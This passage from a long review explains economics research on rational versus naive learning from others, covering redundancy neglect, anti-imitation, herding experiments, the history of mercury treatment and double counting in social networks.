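The published paper states more generally that, over any set of interconnected people, a rational person imitates at most one person on net, and at most one person on net imitates her. Dana's weights on Ben, Cara and Amy are +1, +1 and −1, which add up to one. Amy's influence also adds up to one, because Ben and Cara imitate her and Dana anti-imitates her. The 2013 version has a narrower result, that someone who anti-imitates nobody cannot rationally imitate two people who share an earlier source, as almost any two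 people do once learning is under way.

None of this is visible in a single queue, where a rational diner needs only the latest statement and so has nothing to subtract. In the binary model, she also appears to follow the majority, because the latest choice is never in the minority.

When signals differ enough in strength, a diner may choose B after two others have chosen A. Eyster and Rabin (2011), in *Rational Observational Learning*, point out that a fourth diner with no information of her own should then go to B. The third diner saw the same two choices and also had a signal, so the fourth does best to copy the third.

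### Groups and delays

Anti-imitation appears as soon as several people move at once. Suppose diners arrive in groups of equal size, and each diner sees all earlier groups but not the others in her own. The table shows how much weight she should give each statement from the earlier groups.

| Group size | Latest group | One before | Two before | Three before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
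| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | +4 | −8 |

With groups of three, agreement can be evidence against what everyone agrees on. Eyster and Rabin (2012), in *The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning*, imagine that all six people in the first two groups are 90% sure of A. Each person in the first group must have a signal that favors A by 9 to 1. Together these signals favor A by 729 to 1, so anyone in the second group who is only 90% sure must have a signal that favors B by 81 to 1. Combined, the six signals favor B by 729 to 1. If all six people are only 60% sure of A, the rational belief in A is 23%. With groups of two, the same agreement leaves the odds even, so people in the third group should rely on their own signals.

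These cases arise only when beliefs strengthen more slowly than they should. Usually later groups are much more confident than earlier ones, and rational people still converge on the truth.

The 2012 version also describes a herd forming on a restaurant that nobody has visited. Diners arrive in threes, and some have no signal. Each eats out only if she is at least as sure of one restaurant as a single signal would make her. One person in the first group goes to A and the other two stay at home. Everyone in the second group stays at home. Anyone in that group with no signal, or with a signal for A, would have followed the first diner to A, so all three must have signals for B. B now leads by two signals, three to one, so everyone in the third group goes to B, whatever her own signal.

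Delays in reporting have a similar effect. A trader may see every earlier trade except the one just before hers. If everyone in a queue fails to see only the person directly ahead, a rational person far back imitates about a third of her predecessors, anti-imitates about a third and ignores the rest.

### A different reason to follow the minority

Callander and Hörner (2009), in *The wisdom of the minority*, had already shown that a rational person may do the opposite of what most others do. In their model, people differ in how well informed they are, and they see how many chose each option but not in what order. Suppose a newcomer sees four people in restaurant A and one in restaurant B. The four may well be tourists who copied one another, and the fifth a local who knew enough to ignore them. If so, the newcomer should join the local. Callander and Hörner found that the minority is more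 likely to be right when people differ enough in how well informed they are and well-informed people are not too common, although a lone dissenter can be right even when most people are well informed.

This reasoning depends on the newcomer not seeing how confident each diner was, so that she has to infer from the pattern of choices who probably knew something. In their 2011 version, Eyster and Rabin give a related example in which people do see the order. If very few people have any information, the choices A, A, B are stronger evidence for B than B, B, B, because three identical choices may all follow from one guess, while only an informed person would break with the other two.

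Dana, by contrast, knows exactly how confident everyone is. She subtracts Amy's statement because Ben and Cara have already used it, so she may side against everyone she observed. In Callander and Hörner's single queue, a newcomer without information wants to copy whoever came last, and so never chooses an option that nobody else has chosen.

### Redundancy neglect in general form

Eyster and Rabin also define redundancy neglect, a weaker mistake than naive inference, in which people may notice most of the overlap between others' beliefs. Let each person's action be her stated belief in log odds. People neglect redundancy if there are a number N and a constant c above zero such that, when a person's N latest predecessors all raise their actions by x, she raises hers by at least

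(1 + c) × x

Suppose everyone ahead of a person in a queue raises their action by x. A rational person raises hers by x, because she imitates only her latest predecessor. A naive person imitates all N predecessors and raises hers by Nx, so her c is N − 1. Someone who gives each of her ten latest predecessors only half weight raises hers by 5x, so her c is still 4.

Suppose some signals are arbitrarily strong, everyone gives her own signal some but limited weight, and nobody anti-imitates. Eyster and Rabin prove that if people also neglect redundancy, there is a positive probability that everyone becomes certain of the wrong state. This holds for any c above zero, even if people greatly overweight their own signals.

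The simplest case has N = 1. Each diner multiplies the latest statement by 1 + c and adds her own signal. Relative to the first signal, the weights of all the signals in the queue are

1, 1/(1+c), 1/(1+c)², 1/(1+c)³, …

These weights add up to no more than (1+c)/c, however long the queue. If c is 0.1, the total is at most 11, so all the signals together never have more than eleven times the weight of the first. A misleading start can then outweigh everything that follows. If c is zero, every signal has the same weight, and later signals eventually correct any bad start.

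The probability that a crowd becomes certain of the wrong restaurant can be positive but very small. With the signals from Eyster and Rabin's 2010 simulation, this rule misleads about one crowd in a thousand in this way if c is 0.1, about 6% if c is 0.5, and as many as naive inference does if c is 1. Slight redundancy neglect therefore removes the guarantee of learning the truth, but how much harm it does depends on the setting.

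### Doctors who copy prescriptions

The 2013 version includes a medical example in which the harm can be severe. A disease has infinitely many possible medicines. A good one cures 20% of patients and a bad one 10%. Doctors see what earlier doctors prescribed, but not whether the patients recovered.

The first doctor tries medicines at random until a patient recovers, and then keeps prescribing the one that worked. The recovery doubles the odds that this medicine is good, because good medicines cure twice as often as bad ones. Each later failure multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9. Compared with an untried medicine, the odds after f failures are therefore higher by a factor of

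2 × (8/9)ᶠ

This is 1.11 after five failures and 0.99 after six, so the doctor switches after the sixth.

Later doctors start with the same medicine because they infer that it once cured someone. They would continue with it through five failures, so others usually can't tell from their prescriptions how their own patients fared. Suppose each doctor has an even chance of getting another patient after each one. A doctor shows that she has given up on the medicine only when she prescribes something else to a seventh patient, and one in 64 doctors who use it sees that many. Even if a bad medicine never cures anyone again, 63 doctors on average use it before one visibly rejects it, and 31 of them give it to at least two patients. A rational doctor who sees all these prescriptions knows of only one recovery, so she too should switch after six failures.

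A naive doctor thinks that each of the 31 followers, like the first doctor, kept using the medicine because it had cured someone. So she multiplies the odds by 2 for each of the 32 doctors, and would keep prescribing the medicine through 188 failures in a row.

Eyster and Rabin also compare two histories of an imaginary drug, Deppisol.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | One doctor keeps using it through four patients | Nobody uses it |
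| Period 2, doctors who keep using it for at least two patients | 7 | 1 |
| Period 2, doctors who switch away | 2, after six patients each | 3, after one patient each |
| What a rational doctor infers | 1 recovery, 12 failures | 1 recovery, 3 failures |
| Odds compared with an untried drug | 0.49 | 1.40 |

In both periods, Deppisol is more popular in history A than in history B, but a rational doctor should use it only in history B. Its popularity in period 2 is almost no evidence once it was popular in period 1, because the later doctors were copying the earlier ones. If doctors prescribe one after another and cannot see the order, one doctor's rejection of the drug should outweigh any number of others' continued use.

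Rational doctors eventually settle on a good medicine, because someone will treat enough patients to expose a bad one. Doctors who neglect redundancy may never settle on a good one. If they see few patients each, they almost always stay with the first medicine that accompanies a recovery. When only one medicine in twenty is good, that medicine is bad about 90% of the time. The result holds even if doctors give their own experience far more weight than anyone else's, as long as the relative weight is fixed, because enough followers will always outweigh a doctor's own experience.

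### Mercury and syphilis

Eyster and Rabin give the historical example of mercury, which was the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th century to the early 20th, despite its cost and its horrible and sometimes lethal side effects. Doctors in military hospitals, who kept some of the best records of their time, observed that patients who received little or no treatment did better than those who received mercury. Mercury still remained in wide use until penicillin replaced it.

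Eyster and Rabin think it very unlikely that mercury did syphilis patients more good than harm, but they acknowledge that this is remarkably hard to prove even now. Syphilis and mercury poisoning both develop slowly and unpredictably, and no controlled trial settled the question. Comparing treated with untreated patients is also unreliable, because doctors chose whom to treat. Some evidence suggests that they withheld mercury from the sickest patients, who could not tolerate it, which would have made the treatment look better than it was.

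The model also departs from the history by assuming that even a bad medicine is better than no treatment, whereas mercury may have been worse. Eyster and Rabin offer no evidence about how individual doctors weighed their predecessors' practice against their own results, so mercury's long use is consistent with redundancy neglect but doesn't establish that redundancy neglect caused it.

Evidence that people imitate one another also does not show whether they do so rationally. Eyster and Rabin cite a 2009 field experiment by Cai, Chen and Fang in a chain of Beijing restaurants. Diners responded more strongly when they learned that a dish was among the previous week's most popular than when the restaurant only featured it. Rational diners might do the same, so Eyster and Rabin urge researchers to test whether people imitate too much.

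## Experiments that separate rational imitation from double counting, 2015 to 2021

An experiment can show whether people imitate too much only if rational people and people who double count would behave differently in it. Suppose that people in a single queue each state an exact estimate that everyone behind them sees. The main theories then make different predictions about what a person states, how much her statement depends on each earlier signal compared with her own, and how much she earns.

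| Theory | What a person states | Weight on earlier signals | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian play | The latest statement plus her own signal | 1 for each | The highest possible |
| Full cursedness | Her own signal alone | 0 | The same as if she saw nobody |
| Naive inference | All earlier statements plus her own signal | 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the latest signal back to the first | Can be lower than if she saw nobody |
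| Quantal response | Earlier statements, discounted for others' errors, plus her own signal and a random error | Equal, and below 1 | Reduced by errors, but higher than if she saw nobody |
| Overconfidence | Earlier statements, discounted too much, plus her own signal | Equal, and below 1 | Below Bayesian play, but higher than if she saw nobody |

An overconfident person in this sense reads her own signal correctly but underestimates how well others read theirs.

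Experimenters can't see these weights when people only choose between two urns, but they can infer them when people state on a scale how likely they think each urn is. They can also create other situations in which rational and naive people would act differently. When people move in groups, a rational person has to subtract some of the earlier choices she sees, which a naive person would add. If a person has a much better signal than the people she watches, she should ignore even a long run of identical choices, but a naive person eventually follows it. And if people see how many others chose each option but not in what order, a rational person may side with the minority.

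### Adding up coin flips

Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, presented learning from others as an addition problem. They recruited 168 students at University College London, who played in sets of twelve. A computer simulated 100 coin flips for each participant, and her private signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails, typically about 10 above or below zero. She then estimated the sum of her own signal and the signals of everyone who had moved in earlier periods. She earned £24 for an exact answer, minus 25 pence for each unit of error, down to zero.

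Participants saw all entries from earlier periods but not the signals behind them. Signals add up as log odds do, so the game has the same logic as the restaurant queue but doesn't require participants to use Bayes' rule. Half of the participants moved one at a time for 24 periods, and the other half moved four at a time for six periods. Each person moved twice in a game, and each set of twelve played three games. Nobody learned the true targets until the end.

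In single file, about 75% of entries followed the rational rule of adding one's own signal to the latest entry. Naive inference first differs from this rule in the third period, and from then on the rational rule was 14 times as common. Participants earned £18.25 per entry on average, compared with £16.99 had they used only their own signals.

However, the rule gives the right answer only if everyone earlier has followed it too. Suppose the first ten people all enter about 20. A naive eleventh person adds up the ten entries and enters about 200. The twelfth follows the rational rule and adds her own signal to 200, and each person after her adds a signal to the previous entry. They pass on the full error, although none of them double counts. In one game, five entries by people who added up everything helped push the numbers above 1,800, before later participants returned to numbers near zero.

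After the third period, only 17% of entries hit their target exactly. Of the entries that missed, 72% were wrong in the direction that naive inference implies. Participants would have earned the most by reducing what they inferred from others by 31%, but this would have gained them only 26 pence per entry.

The damage grows as the queue gets longer. Eyster and colleagues simulated games of 48 periods in which 81% of people followed the rational rule, 11% were naive and 8% used only their own signals, roughly the proportions in the experiment. The last person earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by ignoring everyone else. A small minority of naive people can eventually make watching others harmful for everyone, because most people trust the latest entry.

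### Four at a time

When four people move at once, no single entry contains all the earlier information. Let S₁ be the sum of the four signals in period 1, and S₂ the sum of the four in period 2. The entries in period 1 add up to S₁. Each person in period 2 adds all four of these entries to her own signal, so the entries in period 2 add up to 4S₁ + S₂. A person in period 3 wants to count each signal once:

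rational entry = own signal + period-2 entries − 3 × period-1 entries

= own signal + (4S₁ + S₂) − 3S₁ = own signal + S₁ + S₂

She has to anti-imitate the people in period 1, for the same reason that Dana had to subtract Amy's statement. A naive person adds everything:

naive entry = own signal + period-2 entries + period-1 entries

= own signal + 5S₁ + S₂

In later periods, the rational weights on the earlier groups, starting with the latest, are +1, −3, +9, −27 and +81.

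Eyster and colleagues describe one game in detail. Each person's target was the sum of earlier signals and her own, which in this game was never more than 18 away from zero.

| Period | Sum of earlier signals | The four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8, −10, −6, 6 |
| 2 | −18 | −20, −36, 2, −18 |
| 3 | −10 | −24, −98, −12, −96 |
| 4 | −22 | −24, −150, −34, −26 |
| 5 | −22 | −16, −40, −584, −534 |
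| 6 | −12 | −34, −1,654, −2,046, −1,732 |

The entries added up to −18 in period 1 and −72 in period 2. In period 3, a participant with a signal of 6 used the rational rule and entered −72 + 54 + 6 = −12. She missed her target of −4 because two people in period 2 had made mistakes. Another participant, with a signal of −8, added both totals to her signal and entered −72 − 18 − 8 = −98, when her target was −18.

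The largest error of the game came from a participant who applied the rational weights correctly. In period 6 she had a signal of 10 and a target of −2, but she entered −2,046. The participant who entered −34 in the same period was only 4 away from her own target. The rational rule is even more sensitive to earlier people's errors here than in single file, because its large weights multiply them.

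The two treatments had very different results.

| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from period 3 onwards that followed the rational rule | 75% | 16% |
| Entries from period 3 onwards that followed the naive rule | 5% | 23% |
| Misses in the direction of naive inference | 72% | 78% |
| Average earnings per entry | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| Average earnings from own signals alone | £16.99 | £18.32 |

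When four people made entries at a time, participants would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's entries. In the last three periods they earned £8.90 on average, but would have earned £16.60 by using only their own signals. They would have earned the most by discarding 98% of what they inferred from others. By the last period, the average entry was more than 600 away from zero, although the targets in that period had a standard deviation of only about 46.

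About 35% of entries in period 3 followed the rational rule, and 10% did in the later periods, when the arithmetic is harder. Eyster and colleagues knew of no earlier evidence that people rationally anti-imitate. But anti-imitation was too rare to show up in the average. Under the rational rule, each entry from period 1 has a weight of −3 in period 3, and the estimated weight was close to zero.

The signals from period 1 came to have far too much influence, though much less than pure naive inference implies.

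| Period of the entry | Correct weight on period-1 signals | Naive weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 125 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 625 | 19.6 |

Some participants evidently noticed that the numbers had become absurd and entered moderate ones instead. This rarely helped later participants, because others kept adding up the extreme entries.

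Participants may have failed in this treatment partly because the arithmetic is harder. But confusion alone should have produced errors on both sides of the target, and most participants overcounted the early signals. The result also casts doubt on how well people in single file understood the problem. There, someone who adds her signal to the latest number gets the right answer even if she has never thought about what the previous person saw.

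Experience made naive play less common, even without feedback. From period 3 onwards in the first of the three games, 28 entries followed the naive rule and 4 followed the rational one. In the third, 21 followed the naive rule and 29 followed the rational one.

Eyster and colleagues compared a version of quantal response equilibrium with a model in which people make random errors but assume that everyone else is perfectly rational. The second model fitted much better when participants acted one at a time, so they seem to have overlooked others' errors. Quantal response equilibrium fitted better when four participants acted at a time and the errors were very large.

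Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that adding numbers differs from interpreting real people's behavior. People might notice redundancy more easily in a crowd of diners than in a list of numbers. Alternatively, the experiment may have made the redundancy unusually obvious, in which case people neglect it even more in ordinary life. Although the rational rule requires only addition and subtraction, a participant who suspects others of making mistakes has a harder statistical problem to solve.

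### Equal discounts for early and late signals

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021), in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*, reached the opposite conclusion, that people do not overcount early signals at all. Their participants, also at University College London, stated the probability that a good was worth 100 rather than 0. Each had a private signal that was right 70% of the time, and earned more the closer the stated probability was to the truth.

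Each participant after the first made two statements, one after seeing her predecessors' statements and another after also seeing her own signal. The first statement shows what she learned from others, and the change between the two shows how she used her own signal. Later participants saw only her second statement.

The theories imply different weights on the signals of her predecessors. For the fifth person in the queue, they are as follows.

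| Theory | First signal | Second signal | Third signal | Fourth signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Naive inference | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Coarse inference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | k | k | k | k |

In Guarino and Jehiel's 2013 model of coarse inference, people know how often others make each statement in each state of the world, but not how those statements depend on earlier ones. The parameter k is between 0 and 1.

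In the 2018 version of the paper, Angrisani and colleagues estimate that people gave each predecessor's signal a weight of about 0.49. Early signals had no more influence than late ones. If two predecessors' signals favor a value of 100, for example, a Bayesian is 84% sure that the value is 100. Someone who gives each signal a weight of 0.49 is only 70% sure, which is how sure she should be after one signal of her own.

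People gave their own signals a weight of about 1. The first person in the queue did too, with nobody to learn from, so participants did not overestimate how reliable their own signals were. In a separate treatment, 30 people saw several signals directly, one after another, and generally weighted all of them correctly. The discount therefore comes from having to learn from others' statements, not from a general reluctance to change one's mind.

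An overconfident person in this model avoids double counting. She gives the latest statement a weight of k, the one before it k(1−k), the one before that k(1−k)², and so on. Writing s₁ and s₂ for the first two signals, the second person states s₂ + ks₁ in log odds. The third person therefore infers

k × (s₂ + ks₁) + k(1−k) × s₁ = ks₂ + ks₁

The version of quantal response equilibrium that Eyster and colleagues used has the same formula, so it predicts the same pattern of weights. To distinguish the two theories, we can check whether others make enough errors to justify the discount. Participants changed their estimate in the wrong direction after seeing their own signal only 6% of the time. If 6% of people misread their signals, the right k would be about 0.87. To justify a k of 0.49, about a quarter of people would have to misread them.

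Angrisani and colleagues did not test cursedness, which is harder to rule out. A partly cursed person also gives equal weight to early and late signals and reads her own correctly. But the 2005 formula limits how confident others' choices can make her, so the weight she gives each signal should fall as the queue gets longer. The estimated weight fell from 0.65 for the second person to 0.36 for the eighth, then rose to 0.49 for the tenth. These differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data do not clearly favor either explanation.

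Unlike those who moved four at a time in the addition game, these participants gained from watching others. The tenth person earned about 84 points out of a possible 100, compared with about 76 for the first. A person who correctly uses only her own signal earns 79 on average. The first person earned about 96% of what a Bayesian would have earned in the same position, and people near the end of the queue about 90%, but a Bayesian in tenth place has much more information and so would earn more than one in first place.

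### Following the crowd against good evidence

In ordinary urn experiments, such as those Weizsäcker pooled in 2010, following a long run of guesses is usually the right choice. March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, created a situation where it is wrong. Seven people guessed in turn whether the true state was blue or orange, using signals that were right two times in three. Eight others saw those guesses and made their own in private. In different parts of the session, the private guessers' signals were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time.

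A person with an 86% signal should never follow the crowd against her own signal, because her signal carries odds of 6 to 1 and a cascade carries only 4 to 1. A naive person would follow the crowd once it has a lead of three choices.

| Crowd's lead against an 86% signal | Rational belief that the crowd is right | Naive belief that the crowd is right | How often the crowd was right (estimate) | Share who followed the crowd |
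|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 24% | 4% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 33% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% | 33% | 36% |
| 4 | 40% | 73% | 32% | 50% |
| 5 or more | 40% | 84% or more | 38% | 53% |

The rational and naive beliefs are calculated as if both states were equally likely, although March and Ziegelmeyer made blue the true state 55% of the time. The estimates, which reflect how people actually guessed, barely change once the lead reaches two, but participants became more and more willing to follow as the lead grew.

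This made well-informed people worse off than if they had seen no one else's guesses. They made the better guess 98% of the time in the first period, before seeing any others, but only 92% of the time afterwards, even though the crowd usually agreed with their signals.

The same participants followed others too little when their own signals were weak. When their signal had a 57% chance of being right and the crowd had a 60% to 65% chance, they followed the crowd only 55% of the time. People who only gave their own signals too much weight would not also abandon their strongest signals to follow a crowd. The two errors can occur together if people discount each guess but keep counting guesses that add no new information.

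March and Ziegelmeyer ran three more experiments to find the cause. In one, computers replaced the people in the public queue, and each computer's guess revealed its signal. No computer copied another, so it was correct to count every guess as separate evidence. Participants whose own signals were right 86% of the time still followed the computers too readily. The average participant gave up her own signal when it was still 1.4 times as likely to be right as the computers' guesses. Part of the excessive herding therefore comes from overreacting to a run of evidence rather than from double counting.

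In another experiment, the computers followed the rational strategy and so copied one another once a cascade had begun. Participants had a sheet listing what a computer would guess with each signal after every possible history, so they could check whether the latest guess would have been the same with either signal and was therefore uninformative. Participants with 86% signals followed these computers even more readily than they followed the computers that revealed their signals. They knew the computers' strategy, so wrong beliefs about it cannot explain the mistake.

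When people replaced the computers, participants with good signals herded less than they had with the copying computers. But those with weaker signals became too reluctant to follow others, apparently because they thought that others gave their own signals too little attention. This agrees with the mistrust that Angrisani and colleagues inferred from people's statements.

March and Ziegelmeyer conclude that excessive herding comes from quick, intuitive judgments. A guess for blue brings a blue signal to mind, even if the guesser would have chosen blue whatever their own signal. Eyster and colleagues instead attribute double counting to a failure to think through what other people inferred from still others. The computer experiment favors the intuitive explanation, because participants still treated copied guesses as evidence when the sheet made that reasoning unnecessary.

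### When the order is hidden

In *Wise crowds or wise minorities?*, Brunner and Goeree (2009) tested Callander and Hörner's theory that people should sometimes follow a minority. Each participant had a small chance of learning for certain which of two options was right, and otherwise had no private information. In one treatment participants saw the whole sequence of earlier choices, and in the other they saw only how many people had chosen each option.

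Suppose one person in ten is informed, and uninformed people copy a unanimous crowd and toss a coin when the numbers are tied. An uninformed newcomer sees two choices of A and one of B. Most likely, two uninformed people chose A before an informed person chose B. Taking all possible histories into account, the probability that B is right is about 71%.

People who saw the whole sequence followed the latest person, as the theory implies. Those who saw only the totals tended to follow the majority, although the theory implies that they should follow the minority. Following the majority may not have reduced their payoffs much, even though it looks like a preference for popular options. March and Ziegelmeyer report that the choices were close to the best responses to how the other participants actually behaved. A lone dissenter is good evidence only if uninformed people seldom dissent. A model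 that combines different depths of reasoning with random errors fitted Brunner and Goeree's data best.

Other evidence suggests that people do more than count choices. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck compared people who saw a partial sequence of choices with people who saw only a total. Someone who only counts would do equally well in both cases, but according to Angrisani and colleagues, participants did much better with the sequence. They must have used the order to judge what each choice revealed.

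### Why the verdicts differ

The results of the two experiments in which people gave graded estimates one at a time, in single file, differ less than their conclusions suggest. Angrisani and colleagues estimated how the median participant weighted earlier signals, and a minority who double count has little effect on a median. In Eyster and colleagues' single-file games, the median entry also stayed close to its target, and a minority of participants caused most of the error.

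The range of possible answers also affects how large errors can become. Nobody can state a probability above 100%, and Angrisani and colleagues treated a statement of 100% as 99.9%, which is equivalent to about eight signals. In the addition game, an inflated entry can be arbitrarily large, and the next person may pass all of it on.

The experimental results differ on how much people trust the latest statement. Most participants in the addition game built on it without discounting it, while those who stated probabilities gave others' signals only half weight. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that because the addition game was easier, people were more confident that others had done it correctly. Consistent with this, Foroughifar found that people neglected a neighbor's guess less when a computer with a known rule had made it.

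Feedback probably does not explain the difference. Eyster and colleagues gave no feedback during the games, so participants could not learn how far off their entries were, whereas Angrisani and colleagues revealed the true value after every round. But March and Ziegelmeyer also revealed the true state after every round, and their participants still gave up good signals.

How people observe one another is a more convincing explanation. When people move one at a time, the simple habit of building on the latest statement prevents double counting. When four people move at once, no statement is a safe starting point, so people have to recognize the redundancy. The well-informed participants in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment also had to recognize it, to know when a growing crowd had stopped providing new evidence. Rational behavior when people move one at a time is therefore weak evidence of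 how they would behave in these other settings.

People also differ in how much they follow others. March and Ziegelmeyer classified about a third of their private guessers as successful learners, a third as too ready to follow others and a third as too attached to their own signals. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, let people choose between a private signal and their predecessors' guesses, and found sizable groups who favored each. In such a mix, the typical person may imitate too little while the crowd still becomes far too confident, because a few people who add up all the earlier guesses can push the public estimate a long way before anyone corrects it.

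## Double counting in networks, 2003 to 2021

Unlike people in a queue, who each speak once, friends and neighbors talk to one another repeatedly, so an opinion can travel around a circle of friends and come back to the person who first held it. She may then mistake it for independent support.

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule for how a group might reach a common opinion. In each round, everyone replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and her friends' opinions from the round before, and the weights never change. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, connected this kind of learning with a failure to allow for repetition, which they call persuasion bias. Averaging makes sense in the first round, when each opinion rests on separate evidence. From the second round on, the evidence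 behind the opinions overlaps, and a person who still averages them in the same way treats repeated information as new.

### An opinion that comes back

Suppose Amy is friends with Ben and Cara, who don't know each other. Each has eaten once at restaurant A. Based on those meals, Amy rates it 90 out of 100, and Ben and Cara each rate it 30. Each meal is an equally good guide, so the best estimate is the average, 50. All three now follow DeGroot's rule and give equal weight to their own opinion and each one they hear.

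| Round | Amy | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 56.7 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Long run | 55.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

After one round Amy has the right answer. If all three were rational, she would keep it and the other two would copy her. But she hears two friends say 60 and raises her rating, although each of them got to 60 only by averaging her 90 with a 30. She is counting her own opinion again through each friend, so her meal has a weight of 4/9 in her second-round rating, when it should have 1/3.

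In the long run Amy's meal has a weight of 3/7 in everyone's opinion, and Ben's and Cara's have 2/7 each. She has more influence because she has more friends, although she knows no more than they do. DeMarzo and colleagues call this social influence. Amy has the most listeners and also listens to the most people. In a laboratory experiment, Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012), in *Influential listeners*, found that people gained influence both by being heard by many others and by listening to many others.

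Persuasion bias also affects the pattern of disagreement. In this example, the gap between Ben and Cara halves in each round, while any gap between Amy and the average of the other two shrinks to a sixth. If the three discuss many subjects, the longest-lasting disagreement is always between Ben and Cara, with Amy in the middle. DeMarzo and colleagues show that opinions on many separate issues line up this way along a single left-right spectrum.

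Persuasion bias is a broader mistake than naive inference because it extends to sources that everyone knows are shared. Suppose Amy, Ben and Cara have all read a newspaper review that rates a restaurant at 80, and each knows the others have read it. Amy's own meal there suggested 20, and she trusts the meal and the review equally, so she says 50. Ben and Cara have never eaten there and repeat the 80. If Amy makes only the naive inference mistake, she still knows that they are repeating the review and correctly stays at 50. If she has persuasion bias and averages the three opinions, she moves to 70.

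Averaging is also less dangerous because the weights add up to one, so nobody becomes more extreme than the most extreme person she hears. If two friends are each 67% sure of A, someone who averages their beliefs is 67% sure too, while a naive person with no signal of her own adds their log odds and is 80% sure. Golub and Jackson showed in 2010 that a large group can learn the truth by averaging, provided that no one has too much influence. Naive people who act in sequence rarely meet that condition, because the first few influence everyone who acts later.

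### Counting the paths

In *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, Krishna Dasaratha and Kevin He work out how much influence the first few people have. In their model, people state their beliefs one after another, as in the restaurant queue, but each hears only some of those ahead of her.

A naive person adds up the statements she sees, so she counts an earlier signal once for each path by which it reaches her. In the 2014 example of four diners, Ben and Cara each heard Amy, and Dana heard all three. Amy's signal reaches Dana directly, through Ben and through Cara, so a naive Dana counts it three times and every other signal once.

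The chance of a wrong belief follows from these weights if the signals have a normal distribution. Let each signal be a number s that is centered on +1 if A is better and on −1 if B is better, with standard deviation σ. It adds 2s/σ² to the log odds on A. A person who gives the signals weights b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on therefore favors A if the weighted sum of the signals is above zero. When A is better, that sum has mean Σb and standard deviation σ√Σb², so

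P(wrong) = Φ(−Σb / (σ√Σb²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

If a person gives n signals equal weight, Σb/√Σb² is √n, and the chance of error shrinks to zero as n grows. Unequal weights make the ratio smaller. Its square, (Σb)²/Σb², is the number of equally weighted signals that would be just as reliable. Dana's weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 36/12, so her four signals are as reliable as three equally weighted ones.

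To vary the number of links smoothly, Dasaratha and He let everyone give each earlier statement a weight of q, between 0 and 1. This approximates a network in which each person sees each predecessor with probability q, and their simulations of such random networks gave similar results. Every new statement multiplies the public log odds by 1 + q before adding its own signal. From the latest signal back, the weights are therefore

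1, q, q(1+q), q(1+q)², …

In a long queue these signals are worth 1 + 2/q properly counted ones, so the chance that the crowd becomes certain of the wrong state is

P(wrong crowd) = Φ(−√(1 + 2/q) / σ)

The table uses σ = 2, which makes a single signal right 69% of the time.

| Weight on each earlier statement (q) | Properly counted signals the crowd's belief is worth | Chance of a wrong crowd |
|---|---|---|
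| 10% | 21 | 1% |
| 25% | 9 | 7% |
| 50% | 5 | 13% |
| 75% | 3.7 | 17% |
| 100% | 3 | 19% |

If everyone sees everyone ahead of her, an endless naive crowd is no better informed than one person with three signals. More links make the public belief grow faster, so fewer people contribute their own evidence before it overwhelms new signals. A sparse network's advantage takes time to appear, because people early in it have little to learn from. With no links, everyone relies on her own signal and is wrong 31% of the time.

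Dasaratha and He prove that, in general networks, naive people are sure to learn the truth only if each person's share of the total weight falls to zero as the network grows. Otherwise a sufficiently misleading signal from one influential person can fool everyone who comes later. They also find that when the members of two groups mostly watch their own group, adding links between the groups makes it more likely that both become certain of the wrong state. If people reveal only a choice between A and B, the two groups can also disagree forever, no matter how many choices their members see from the other group.

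### Sparse and dense networks

If people double count, extra links should do harm, so researchers can test for double counting without working out what each person should have believed. For *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2019) recruited 1,040 people on Amazon's online labor market and put them in sequences of 40. Each person guessed which of two states was true, using a signal that was right 69% of the time and the guesses of the predecessors she could see. She had a 25% chance of seeing each predecessor in 130 sparse networks and a 75% chance in 130 dense ones. Participants knew this probability but not who had seen whom. Everyone took part in ten sequences, always in the same position, and earned 25 cents for each correct guess.

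Before collecting data, Dasaratha and He committed to comparing the last eight people in each sequence. In the sparse networks, these people were right 8.7 percentage points more often than a person who makes the best use of her signal alone. In the dense networks, they gained only 4.1 points, although they saw about three times as many guesses. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

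Rational people could not have produced the 4.6-point gap in accuracy between sparse and dense networks. It isn't feasible to compute how rational people would guess in a random network of 40, so Dasaratha and He calculated a minimum for their accuracy in a dense one. If each person uses only her own signal and the guess of the latest predecessor she sees, and does so as well as possible, the 33rd person is right 97% of the time. Rational people who also use the other guesses do at least as well, so a sparse network could improve on a dense one by about three points at most. Actual accuracy was far lower, at 78% in sparse networks and 73% in dense ones. Random mistakes or putting too much weight on one's own signal could explain that, but they would not by themselves explain why people who saw more guesses were less accurate.

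The last eight people went against their own signals almost equally often, 138 times in the sparse networks and 136 times in the dense ones, so different degrees of attachment to one's own signal don't explain the difference between the networks either. When they went against their signals, they were right 82% of the time in the sparse networks but only 71% in the dense ones, where the people they followed had all seen the same people's choices.

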